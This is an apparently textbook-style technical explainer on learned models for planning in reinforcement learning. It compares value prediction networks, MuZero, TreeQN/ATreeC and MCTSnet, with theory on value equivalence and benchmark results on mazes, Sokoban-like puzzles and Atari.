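In the deterministic maze, VPN(5) beat the DQN by 0.63 points, or about a third of a goal per episode. This is a large part of the available range, since an exhaustive search for the best route scored only 9.71. VPN(1) achieved a little under half of the gain, so the division into modules helps even with minimal look-ahead. The rest of the gain may not come entirely from deeper planning, because VPN(5) also learned to make predictions five steps ahead. On the unfamiliar mazes, VPN(5) did better than the nearest-goal program, while the DQN did worse.

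Predicting observations did no harm in the deterministic maze, where OPN(5) could predict them almost perfectly. In the stochastic maze, OPN(5) scored 7.55, lower than the 7.85 that DQN scored without planning. Oh and colleagues found that OPN's predictions there were blurred averages of the possible futures. Suppose a goal is equally likely to move into the agent's corridor, where it is worth 2 points, or behind a wall, where it is worth nothing. The correct value is 1. A deterministic network that minimises the error of its predicted image will output the average of the two images, with half a goal in each place. No such image occurs in the real maze, so the value network's output for it could be almost anything. The planner therefore computes V(E[x]), the value of the average observation, instead of E[V(x)], the average of the values.

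The VPN is deterministic too, but its training compares the predicted value with actual returns. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals their average, which is 1 in the example, and the abstract state can take whatever form produces that number. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the state space is connected and the relevant functions are continuous, some deterministic transition always gives the correct expected value one step ahead. Roughly speaking, if one possible outcome is worth 2 and another 0, some state in between is worth exactly 1. The proof covers only a single step and doesn't show that training will find this transition.

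Oh and colleagues also varied the planning depth from 1 to 10 after training in the deterministic maze. Planning deeper than in training improved results when the training depth was greater than 2. A VPN trained to predict ten steps ahead with a planning depth of five did best at a depth of ten. But scores with one-step planning got worse as the training depth increased, plausibly because training adjusts the modules to work well when the planner averages estimates over a whole path, so each estimate can be less accurate.

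Oh and colleagues also tested the VPN on nine Atari games, which have more complex images. The VPN planned three options ahead, about half a second of play, and outscored a DQN of similar size in seven of the nine. It scored 5,628 to the DQN's 2,951 in Seaquest, but lost narrowly in Ms. Pacman, 2,689 to 2,804. Oh and colleagues suggest that even such a short look-ahead may help the agent choose actions, but also that learning to predict several steps of rewards and values may produce a better abstract state, or that planning may speed up learning by providing more accurate targets. The published Atari scores cover only the DQN and the full VPN, so they can't separate these explanations.

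### Value equivalence

A formal account of such models came three years later from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who applied it to VPNs and value iteration networks, among others. It starts from a single Bellman update. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

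where π selects the action and the model determines r and s′. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update in every state, for every policy and every function in those sets.

Suppose an action in the real environment leads to state A or state B with equal probability, where v(A) = 4 and v(B) = 0. In a learned model, the same action always leads to state C, where v(C) = 2. The average of v is 2 in both cases, so the model matches the environment on v even though they share no outcomes. A second function that is 1 in A and B but 0 in C would distinguish them.

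Grimm and colleagues proved that requiring a model to agree with the environment on more policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that requiring agreement on all policies and all functions leaves only the true model. With 100 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a transition model has 39,600 free numbers. Agreement on 4 independent policies and 50 independent functions leaves at most 20,000 of them free, and agreement on the same policies and 100 independent functions leaves none. With fewer requirements, a network too small to represent the whole environment may still be able to represent a value-equivalent model exactly. Grimm and colleagues also showed that the standard method of fitting a model to observed transitions can fail to find such a model even when the network can represent one.

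*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) simplified the condition. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition, even for the set of all policies, because they can treat irrelevant features in any way. One such model of a four-room maze gives the correct value for every policy but allows diagonal moves that the real maze forbids, so correct values don't guarantee that a simulated route is possible.

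If the condition holds for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is guaranteed to be the best in the environment too. The guarantee fails if even one policy is left out, because that policy may be the only optimal one. A task with 100 states and 4 actions has 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60, and an agent collects data from only the few it has followed.

That data can also make a value-only model's predictions wrong for the policies it does cover. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. The sequence "visit the forest, then hug" is worth 0.25 on average. But an experienced agent hugs only teddies,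 so in its records this sequence almost always earned 1. A model that predicts reward from the starting state and the sequence of actions, without being given which bear the agent met, learns a value close to 1. If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner with this model will go to the forest, where even the best behaviour earns only 0.5 on average.

Rezende and colleagues count the VPN among the models with this structure, because its simulations receive no new observations after the first. The problem arises only when chance or hidden information affects what the agent sees later. Oh and colleagues had noticed a related bias, and in Collect they trained the outcome module on an additional million transitions from a random policy, which slightly improved performance. Random actions break the link between bears and hugs because they don't depend on what the agent sees, but a random policy rarely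 reaches the interesting parts of a hard task. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model an extra input from the agent's decision process, chosen so that the action depends on the observation only through that input.

### MuZero: a value-only model under ordinary MCTS

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the VPN as perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero. MuZero has an encoder like the VPN's, and a dynamics function replaces the transition and outcome modules. Its prediction function outputs the value of each abstract state and a policy prior, which the VPN lacks. The main change is that MuZero searches with MCTS instead of expanding to a fixed depth, and the hand-written control of this search is almost the same as AlphaZero's.

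AlphaZero uses the programmed rules of a game to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it can query the real environment. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves and continue after the game is over. Training reduces the harm because the policy prior learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games, and the value function learns to keep predicting the final result after the end.

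To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position and runs the dynamics function for five steps using the moves actually played. Training reduces the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy prior at each step. The reward target is the observed reward. The value target is the result of the game or, in Atari, the rewards over the next few steps plus a later search value. The policy prior learns from the search's visit counts, as in AlphaZero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that only rewards, values and policies enter the error, so the transition itself has no target.

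A model trained in this way can support very strong play. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength without being given the rules and with a smaller network at each node. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. It outscored the previous best agent, R2D2, which had no learned model, in 42 of those games.

MuZero's transitions are deterministic, like the VPN's. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which learns a model that includes chance events and searches over them. It matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and the puzzle 2048, and it played Go as well as MuZero.

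However, MuZero's training method is poorly suited to stochastic models. Voelcker and colleagues showed that the value error biases training towards models with too little randomness. Suppose the next state is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability. A correct stochastic model samples one of these outcomes at random, and its sample differs from the real outcome half the time, so its average squared error is 8. A model that always predicts 2 has an error of 4, so minimising the error favours it. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting their variance from the error. Even with this correction, they recommend training the value function with a separate method, because the MuZero error doesn't ensure the right value for each state.

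### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Grimm and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reducing MuZero's training error also reduces a bound on the proper value equivalence error, but only for the policy that the agent is currently following. This result is much weaker than the claim in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes MuZero's model as value-equivalent, meaning that it preserves the quantities needed for control. When Grimm and colleagues added an error term for stored past policies, MuZero's Atari scores improved by a small but significant amount.

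*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the error in trained models by running the same sequences of actions in the learned model and in the real environment, then comparing the discounted sums of rewards. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

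The first comparison used actions from the agent's own behaviour, on which the models should be most accurate. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones, even though no sequence was longer than those used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

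He and colleagues also measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They then used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models made large errors on later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can't identify an unfamiliar policy as better if the model assigns it the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

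To test how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS in the learned model and in the real environment's dynamics. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that good leaf evaluations could not hide the model's errors. They ran the search both with the usual policy prior and with the same prior for every action, which they call free search.

Free search, which omits the policy prior, worked with the true dynamics. With the learned model, it had some success in Cart Pole, though far less than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the prior helped a great deal. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the prior and enough simulations did better than the prior alone, though the improvement was small compared with what the true dynamics allowed. In Breakout, search with the prior did not beat the prior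 alone.

A good prior speeds up any search by directing it to promising actions, but that benefit should fade as the number of simulations grows. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the gap between searching with and without the prior was larger for the learned model than for the true dynamics, and it did not shrink as quickly. He and colleagues concluded that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate, because the prior learns to imitate the agent's behaviour and the model is most reliable on that behaviour. They checked this in Cart Pole by measuring the model's error along the paths that each search visited, and found smaller errors when the search used the prior.

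PUCT may never try an action with a very low prior, so AlphaZero's search can miss a good but surprising move. MuZero has the same weakness, but the low prior also protects its search from futures that its learned model simulates incorrectly.

Free search was a stress test, not the way MuZero normally plays. With its value network, MuZero's full search did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training in these tasks. He et al. therefore suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies. They present this as speculation, and they tested only three deterministic tasks, using MuZero without the additional training objectives that some later versions use.

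Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) approached the same problem in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by training MuZero together with a decoder that turns each abstract state back into a picture of the game. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few simulated moves and became blurred after about 20. In three Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. In a decoded Gomoku search tree, boards were blurred wherever the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a win. The values still remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

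Guei and colleagues also found a reason why the errors do less damage than expected. MCTS averages values over many nodes, and in Go the predicted values on successive simulated moves were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averages over 15 or 30 moves were much more accurate than single values. They measured these averages along moves that the agent had actually played, so the result need not conflict with the failure of free search. Averaging also only cancels errors in opposite directions. In Pong it made no significant difference because the model's errors were consistently in one direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

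## TreeQN and ATreeC: training through a fixed tree

A value prediction network plans with a tree, but its training corrects only the predictions along the options the agent took, so the network never learns directly from the errors in its search. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) removed this mismatch with TreeQN, a network that builds a complete tree of abstract states whenever it estimates Q-values. Training sends the error in those estimates back through the tree. ATreeC uses the same tree to produce a policy.

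### Building the tree

TreeQN begins like a DQN, with convolutional layers that turn the observation into a vector z. This abstract state has 128 numbers in a box-pushing puzzle and 512 in Atari games. A DQN would compute its Q-values directly from z. TreeQN first predicts the abstract state that would follow each action a:

z_a = z + tanh(W_a z)

Each action has its own matrix of learned weights, W_a, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Because the equation adds a change to the old state, anything the action doesn't change can carry over. The final version of the paper, published in 2018, puts another step before this one, z ← z + tanh(W_env z), which uses the same matrix for all actions and so can represent changes that happen whatever the agent does.

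TreeQN applies the same matrices to each new state until it reaches a set depth d. With four actions and a depth of 3, it makes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions for every move. With 18 actions, the most an Atari game offers, a depth of 2 takes 342 predictions and a depth of 3 takes 6,174. Mittal and Lee (2024) point out in *Differentiable Tree Search Network* that this growth restricts TreeQN to shallow trees.

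Sharing the matrices is meant to make an action have the same effect wherever it occurs in the tree. The network could get around this by using different kinds of vectors at different levels, for instance longer ones further down. To discourage that, TreeQN divides each state by its length before every transition:

z ← z / ‖z‖

The vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, but the length can no longer change from level to level.

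Two small networks, or heads, then read rewards and values from the abstract states:

r̂(z) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

V(z) = w · z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reward head outputs one predicted reward per action, and the value head outputs a single number. Both heads have the same weights everywhere in the tree. TreeQN combines their outputs from the leaves upward:

Q(z,a) = r̂_a(z) + γ V^λ(z_a)

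V^λ(z) = V(z) at a leaf

V^λ(z) = (1 − λ) V(z) + λ · backup of Q(z,·) at any other node

The mixing parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the deeper levels get. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first level. At λ = 1, the value head affects the estimate only at the leaves. When λ is in between, the values of intermediate states also contribute directly, which encourages meaningful state representations and limits the effect of one extreme leaf. A value prediction network with a planning depth of 2 mixes its estimates in the same way, with λ = 0.5.

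### A backup that trains every branch

In the 2017 version of the paper, the backup was a hard maximum over actions. The 2018 version replaced it with a weighted average that gives larger values larger weights:

backup(x) = Σ xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

For two leaves worth 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. The backup is then 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 3 ≈ 2.76, compared with 3 for a hard maximum.

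The difference matters mainly for training, which adjusts each part of the network according to how much a small change there would alter the output. With a hard maximum, a small change to the leaf worth 1 doesn't alter the output, so the leaf worth 3 receives all of the correction, and the leaf worth 1 and the states leading only to it receive none. With the soft backup, both leaves receive a correction, because a small increase in the better leaf raises the result by 1.09 times that amount, while a small increase in the worse leaf lowers it by 0.09 times that amount.

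The sign is negative because raising the worse leaf's value shifts weight away from the better leaf. If the agent's return is higher than predicted, training raises the value of the leaf worth 3 and slightly lowers the value of the leaf worth 1, although the agent may have learned nothing about the second leaf. Training can thus change a branch's value because of its effect on the final estimate, even if the new value is no better at predicting what would happen in that branch.

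The soft backup divides the values by a temperature before exponentiating them. A low temperature gives almost all the weight to the best value, so the backup is close to a maximum, while a high one gives nearly equal weights. Farquhar and colleagues left the temperature at 1, which makes the backup sensitive to the scale of the rewards. For leaves worth 0.1 and 0.3, it gives 0.21, close to the plain average of 0.2. In the box-pushing puzzle, a step onto an obstacle carries a penalty of 0.2, so the backup nearly averages two branches that differ only by such a step.

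TreeQN learns from ordinary reinforcement learning targets. The agent plays 16 copies of the game for five steps each, and training compares the estimated Q-value of each action taken with the rewards that followed plus a discounted estimate of the last state's value. Only the action taken has a target, so the correction enters the tree through that action's branch. The soft backup then spreads it over all the sequences that could follow, including those the agent never tried. With four actions and a depth of 3, the correction reaches 21 of the 84 predicted states. An additional error term compares the predicted reward for the action taken with the reward received.

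The fixed shape of the tree makes this training manageable. Mittal and Lee proved that if the parts of the network are continuous in their weights, so are the Q-values from a full tree of fixed depth. A search that expands only promising nodes lacks this guarantee, because a tiny change in a weight can make it build a different tree and output a very different value.

TreeQN learns the model, the rewards and the values, but the designer fixes how the search runs. It expands every action at every node, stops at depth d and combines the results by a formula with no trained parts. It learns less about how to search than a value prediction network, whose trained values determine which options are pruned.

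### ATreeC: the same tree as a policy

ATreeC adds one operation to the root of the tree. It converts the Q-values into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(Q(z,a)) / Σ exp(Q(z,a′))

If the tree outputs 2.76 for one action and 1.76 for another, the agent takes the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs, so adding 10 to both would leave them unchanged. The outputs no longer have to equal expected returns.

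ATreeC is trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate estimate of the current state's value, which ATreeC computes from z without a tree. Training makes an action more probable when the return that follows is higher than the critic's estimate, and less probable when it is lower. Changing one action's probability also changes the others, so the correction passes through every branch from the root, not only the branch of the action taken.

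### Box pushing: gains with and without depth

Farquhar and colleagues built a puzzle inspired by Sokoban. An agent, 12 boxes, five goals and six obstacles start at random positions in the central 6 × 6 squares of an 8 × 8 grid. Pushing a box onto a goal earns 1 point and removes the box. Each step subtracts 0.01 points. The agent and boxes can move onto obstacles, but each such move carries a penalty of 0.2. The episode ends after 75 steps or when the agent leaves the grid. Bad pushes can still be irreversible, though the empty border keeps boxes from starting where they can't be pushed to a goal.

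TreeQN learned faster than a DQN and became much better at avoiding obstacles and lining up boxes with goals. With a tree of depth 2, it learned faster and performed better by the end of training than with a tree of depth 1, and depth 3 did better still. ATreeC clearly outperformed an A2C agent without a tree, but it performed about the same at depths 1, 2 and 3.

Tasfi and Capretz obtained the data from Farquhar and colleagues. Their paper, *Dynamic Planning Networks* (2018), gives average rewards for each design at its best depth, over 12 training runs of 40 million steps.

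| Training method | Without a tree | With a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 3.96 (DQN) | 5.08 (TreeQN, depth 3) |
| Actor-critic | 5.62 (A2C) | 6.68 (ATreeC, depth 1) |

The tree adds a little over one point in both rows. Changing the training method adds more, and A2C with no tree outscores the deepest TreeQN. Farquhar and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to choosing moves at random. TreeQN and DQN sometimes moved back and forth between two squares with nearly equal values, and a policy that gives both moves some probability can break out of that loop.

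They suspect that ATreeC gained nothing from depth because it was already close to the best possible score. That may be part of the reason, but a somewhat higher score was possible, since a planning network that Tasfi and Capretz trained on the same puzzle averaged 6.99.

### Atari: most of the gain comes at depth 1

The Atari experiments used the same nine games as the tests of value prediction networks. Each decision lasts ten frames, so a tree of depth 2 looks about a third of a second ahead. The scores below come from the 2017 version of the paper, whose trees used the hard maximum. The number after a method's name is its tree depth, and "n-step DQN" is a DQN trained in the same way as TreeQN.

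| Game | VPN | n-step DQN | TreeQN-1 | TreeQN-2 | A2C | ATreeC-1 | ATreeC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,429 | 2,472 | 2,819 | 3,096 | 2,776 | 3,758 | 2,917 |
| Amidar | 641 | 1,329 | 1,271 | 1,186 | 1,910 | 2,065 | 2,106 |
| Crazy Climber | 54,119 | 110,947 | 116,034 | 116,779 | 103,866 | 131,655 | 123,257 |
| Enduro | 382 | 897 | 913 | 915 | 934 | 931 | 891 |
| Frostbite | 3,811 | 3,054 | 893 | 1,360 | 305 | 302 | 781 |
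| Krull | 15,930 | 12,405 | 12,344 | 11,980 | 6,282 | 11,067 | 6,485 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,689 | 3,290 | 3,507 | 3,426 | 5,172 | 4,964 | 5,225 |
| Q*bert | 14,517 | 16,323 | 17,082 | 17,355 | 24,872 | 25,208 | 104,657 |
| Seaquest | 5,628 | 3,271 | 8,974 | 14,654 | 1,739 | 1,753 | 1,756 |

Each figure outside the VPN column is the best average that three training runs reached at any point. Each VPN score is the average of the best five of an unspecified number of runs, which favors the VPN. TreeQN-2 still beats the VPN in seven games. But the n-step DQN, which has no tree, beats it in six, so much of TreeQN's lead over the VPN probably comes from the training setup.

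TreeQN-2 beat the n-step DQN in six games, but the margin was large only in Seaquest and, to a lesser extent, Alien. Farquhar and colleagues note that looking ahead helps in both games. A wrong turn in Alien can trap the player in a corridor, and in Seaquest the player has to decide when to surface for oxygen. None of the agents explored beyond the early part of Frostbite.

TreeQN has more weights than a plain DQN, so comparing the two cannot show whether an improvement comes from the tree or from the extra weights. For a game with 18 actions, the action matrices alone contain 4.7 million weights. The 2018 version controls for network size with two larger reactive baselines, DQN-Wide and DQN-Deep. Comparing tree depths avoids the problem, because TreeQN-1 and TreeQN-2 have the same number of weights and differ only in how often they apply them.

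Going from depth 1 to depth 2 changed TreeQN's score by less than 10% in seven of the nine games. The main exception is Seaquest, where the score rose from 8,974 to 14,654. In each of the six games where TreeQN-2 beat the n-step DQN, depth 1 alone accounted for at least half of the gain. ATreeC shows no consistent pattern. The second level coincides with a fourfold rise in Q*bert and a fall of about 40% in Krull, but with three runs per agent, a single unusual run could have caused either change.

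A tree of depth 1 involves almost no planning, but it splits each Q-value into the reward for the next step and the value of the state that follows. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the two parts are easier to learn separately. All actions also share one value head, so experience with one action can improve the estimates for the others. Splitting the Q-value seems to account for much of TreeQN's advantage in Atari.

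Farquhar and colleagues suspect that deeper trees helped less in these games than in box pushing because the dynamics are more complex and the larger abstract states make training harder. Another reason may be that these games, like many popular test environments, require little look-ahead. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that in most environments MuZero did about as well with simple, shallow planning as with more complex planning.

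### What the trees contain

In the box-pushing puzzle, some of the trees make sense to a human reader. In one position, the agent could push a box onto a goal by moving either left or right. The two highest-valued sequences were right then left and left then right, which reflected that the agent should come back for the other box. Going left first had the higher value after one level of the tree, but after two levels the higher value was for going right, which let the agent quickly reach another box beside a goal.

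But many of the highest-valued sequences did not match what the agent did next. They often repeated one action, even where that was a poor plan. Some mismatch is normal in any planner that searches again after every move, because each new search reaches one step further than the last. However, this does not explain why a poor sequence would get the highest value in a puzzle with simple, predictable moves.

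Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the network uses these branches for extra computation. Training requires the root estimates to be accurate and the first predicted reward to match the real one, but it doesn't require the state two levels down to represent the situation two moves later. Some Atari games, for example, offer redundant actions, such as doing nothing or firing while moving. The agents avoided these actions in play but gave them high values below the first level, apparently using them to refine the estimate without simulating any particular move.

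An obvious remedy is to train each predicted abstract state to match the encoding of the state the agent actually reached. Farquhar and colleagues tried this and found no benefit, so inaccurate states did not limit the scores in their tests. Later systems had more success with the idea. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), trains its model to match encoded states up to five steps ahead. This matching proved critical in most environments with complex images and little data. EfficientZero reached a median of 116% of human performance on 26 games after 100,000 steps in each, about two hours of play. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) reports that removing a similar training term substantially lowered scores in most of the five Atari games tested.

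The amount of data probably explains part of the disagreement. Rewards and values give the model only a few numbers to learn from at each step, while an encoded state gives it hundreds. The extra numbers help most when experience is scarce, and TreeQN's agents had plenty of experience. They took 4 million steps just to reduce their random exploration to its final level. EfficientZero also uses a different matching error and treats the encoding of the real state as a fixed target. If training could adjust both the prediction and the target, the network could reduce the mismatch by encoding all states alike.

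### A planner with a poor model, or a useful network shape?

One interpretation is that TreeQN plans, but with an inaccurate model. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as a tree search over a learned abstract decision process that approximates the optimal values. The readable trees and the gains from depth in the box-pushing puzzle support this interpretation. The mismatch between abstract and real states does not refute this interpretation, since a value-equivalent model need not resemble the environment. MuZero has a similar defect and still searches. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that its simulated states often drift away from the encodings of the real ones, and that additional training terms can bring them closer and make the search easier to interpret.

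The alternative is that the tree is a useful structure for a network, whether or not it performs planning. Farquhar and colleagues themselves describe TreeQN this way, as a model-free method that replaces the last layers of a DQN with a network that reuses its weights. Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and scalable methods for deep reinforcement learning*, presents tree-search planning as an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that speeds up learning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, also class the training as model-free, but they allow that a network with such a structure may learn a planning algorithm of its own. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) places joint training of a model and a planner under "implicit model-based RL". It notes that optimization may find something better than a hand-made design, but that the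 model learns only from rewards and values.

Replacing a predicted state in a branch with an accurate one could help distinguish the two interpretations. If TreeQN plans, the replacement should usually improve its decisions. If the branches serve as general-purpose computation, the replacement could make the decisions worse, because the later layers depend on whatever representation the branches learned during training. The published experiments do not include this test. The gains from depth in box pushing cannot distinguish the interpretations either, since each new level adds computation as well as look-ahead.

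For Atari, the second interpretation fits better because it explains why a large share of the gain appears at depth 1 and why actions that the agents avoid get high values. In box pushing, the evidence is more mixed, and some look-ahead seems likely. Even so, the tree did not make ATreeC strong at Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues found that it solved 57% of test levels, fewer than an ordinary convolutional network.

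## MCTSnet: learned selection and backup rules

Guez and colleagues gave MCTSnet a perfect simulator of Sokoban, so it has no model to learn. They instead trained the rules that choose which moves to explore, what to store about each position and how to combine the results. TreeQN, by contrast, learns the contents of its tree but uses a fixed tree shape and a fixed formula for combining values. Each MCTSnet simulation still follows the MCTS steps of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

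### MCTS and MCTSnet line by line

The table follows one simulation, and the final choice of a move, through both algorithms.

| Step | MCTS with a value network | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored at a node | Visit counts N(s) and N(s,a), averages Q(s,a) | A memory vector h of 128 numbers |
| Choosing an action at a node | Apply the UCT formula to the counts and averages | Sample from π(a given h), the simulation policy network |
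| Taking the action | The simulator returns the next state and the reward | The same |
| Evaluating a new leaf | Compute its value V(s) | h ← ε(s), where ε is the embedding network |
| Updating a node on the way back | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + (R − Q(s,a)) / (N(s,a) + 1) | h ← β(h, h′, r, a), where β is the backup network and h′ is the child's vector |
| Choosing the real move | Take the root action with the most visits | ρ(h) at the root gives a probability for each move, where ρ is the readout network |

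MCTSnet also counts visits, but only to detect when the search reaches a state for the first time. None of its four networks takes the counts as input.

The embedding network takes a Sokoban position as four 10 × 10 grids, which mark the walls, the player, the boxes and the targets. Convolutional layers and a final linear layer turn these grids into the position's initial memory vector, which has 128 numbers. The readout network is much smaller, with a single hidden layer. All nodes and simulations share the same weights, so a longer search takes more computation but no more weights.

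A search with four simulations from a root state, A, shows how the networks work together. The first simulation ends at A because the search has not visited it yet, and the embedding network gives A a vector. In the second simulation, the simulation policy picks a move at A that leads to a new state, B. The embedding network gives B a vector, and the backup network uses it to update A's vector. The third simulation takes another move from A to a new state, C, and updates A's vector again, leaving B's unchanged. The fourth simulation goes from A through B to a new state, D. The backup network updates B's vector using D's, then updates A's using B's updated vector. Finally, the readout network turns A's vector into probabilities for the real move.

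In ordinary MCTS, D's score would reach A almost unchanged, adjusted only for the rewards along the way and the discount factor. In MCTSnet, D affects A only through B's vector. If D is a dead end but B has another good move, the backup network can leave B's vector nearly unchanged, so D's failure may not affect A. In ordinary MCTS, the average values at both A and B would fall.

### Vectors instead of averages

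A single average can hide differences that matter to a planner. Suppose a search has tried two moves four times each. One returned 0.5 every time, and the other returned 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both average 0.5, but a player who controls the later moves can reach the second move's good results and avoid its bad ones. People have added this kind of information to MCTS by hand. For example, *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) stores a running variance next to the mean at each node and introduces selection formulas that use it. The change takes only three lines of code and one extra stored number, but someone had to choose variance. With a memory vector, training can determine whether to store variances, counts or other useful information.

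The backup network has the form

h ← h + g(φ) · f(φ)

Here φ stands for the network's inputs, which are the parent's vector, the child's vector, the reward and the action. The function f computes a change to the parent's vector, and the gate g, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of that change to apply. When g is 0, the new result leaves the parent's vector unchanged.

The running mean of ordinary MCTS has the same form, with a change of R − Q and a gate of 1/(N + 1). If the average is 0.6 after four visits and the next simulation returns 0.1, the change is −0.5, the gate is 1/5 and the new average is 0.5. A gate of 1 when R exceeds Q, and 0 otherwise, would produce a maximum instead, and the stored value would remain 0.6. MCTSnet's backup could therefore learn to approximate an average, a maximum, or each in different positions. It could also learn a rule that resembles neither, because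 training never requires any part of the vector to equal a value.

Ordinary MCTS keeps a separate average for every action. MCTSnet instead stores the results of all four moves in one 128-number vector per state. Its backup network takes the action as an input, so it can record each move's results differently.

### The selection network

In its basic form, the simulation policy is a small network that takes a node's vector and outputs a score ψ(s,a), called a logit, for each action. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(ψ(s,a)). Guez and colleagues also built a version with more structure:

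ψ(s,a) = w₀ · log μ(s,a) + w₁ · u(h, h′)

The first term contains a policy prior μ(s,a), which comes from a separate small network that does no search and is trained on the same examples as MCTSnet. The second term comes from another small network, u, which compares the current node's vector h with the vector h′ of the state that the action leads to. The weights w₀ and w₁ set the influence of each term.

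For example, suppose the prior gives probability 0.7 to moving up and 0.1 to each of the other moves, and both weights are 1. Before the search has found anything of interest, u is 0 for every move, so the search follows the prior. Then a simulation finds a promising position to the left, and u for that move rises to 2. The value for moving left becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, compared with 0.7 for moving up. Rescaling the four values to add up to 1 gives the next simulation a probability of 0.45 of going left, 0.43 of going up and 0.06 of going in each other direction.

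PUCT also combines a prior with what the search has found, but it uses a fixed formula in which visit counts direct the search towards less-visited actions. MCTSnet has no built-in rule for this. Random sampling provides some variety, but the simulation policy has to learn from data when to leave a branch that is no longer useful. It can do so because a node's vector changes after every visit. MCTSnet also lacks the long-run guarantee that Kocsis and Szepesvári proved for UCT, since a trained readout network may not become more accurate with a longer search.

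Hand-written selection rules are still the usual starting point. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes deterministic rules such as UCT and PUCT as the traditional choice, and the variance-based formulas above were also designed by hand.

### What stays fixed

MCTSnet trains the leaf evaluation, the selection rule, the backup rule, and the readout that replaces choosing the most visited move. Several other important parts of the search are not trained.

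The simulator always returns the correct next state and reward, so the search avoids the main difficulty of MuZero, whose simulations can reach states that its model predicts badly. Guez and colleagues suggest that a learned model could replace the simulator, and that the search might learn to make good use of an imperfect model, but they did not test this.

Each simulation also starts at the root and, after the first, adds exactly one new leaf, so the simulation policy can't jump to a node elsewhere in the tree or expand several moves at once. Each simulation updates only the nodes on its path. Results in one branch can therefore affect another only by changing the vector of a node they share, such as the root, which influences later choices there.

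The number of simulations, M, doesn't depend on the position. Guez and colleagues allow M to be drawn at random, but even then the network doesn't control when the search stops. With M fixed at 25, it runs as many simulations in a corridor with one sensible move as it does before a push that could make the level unsolvable.

After a real move, MCTSnet could keep the part of the tree below that move, as many MCTS programs do, along with the vectors stored there. This would carry information from one real move to the next.

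### Training on the moves of a larger search

Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet to imitate an ordinary MCTS program that used a trained value network and ran about 2,000 simulations per move, compared with 25 for MCTSnet in most experiments. The ordinary program also kept the relevant part of its tree between moves and detected when different move sequences of the same length led to the same position.

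The training data consisted of 250,000 games on different levels. The teacher solved about 92% of these levels in an average of 60 steps, and the other games ended after 100 steps, which gives roughly 16 million position-move pairs. About an eighth come from levels the teacher failed to solve, where some moves must have been mistakes or followed one. Another 2,500 games served as a test set.

For each position s, the network runs a complete search and outputs a probability for the teacher's move a*. The search involves random choices of path, which the formula denotes by z. Training minimises the average loss over these choices:

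ℓ(s, a*) = E[ −log p(a* | s, z) ]

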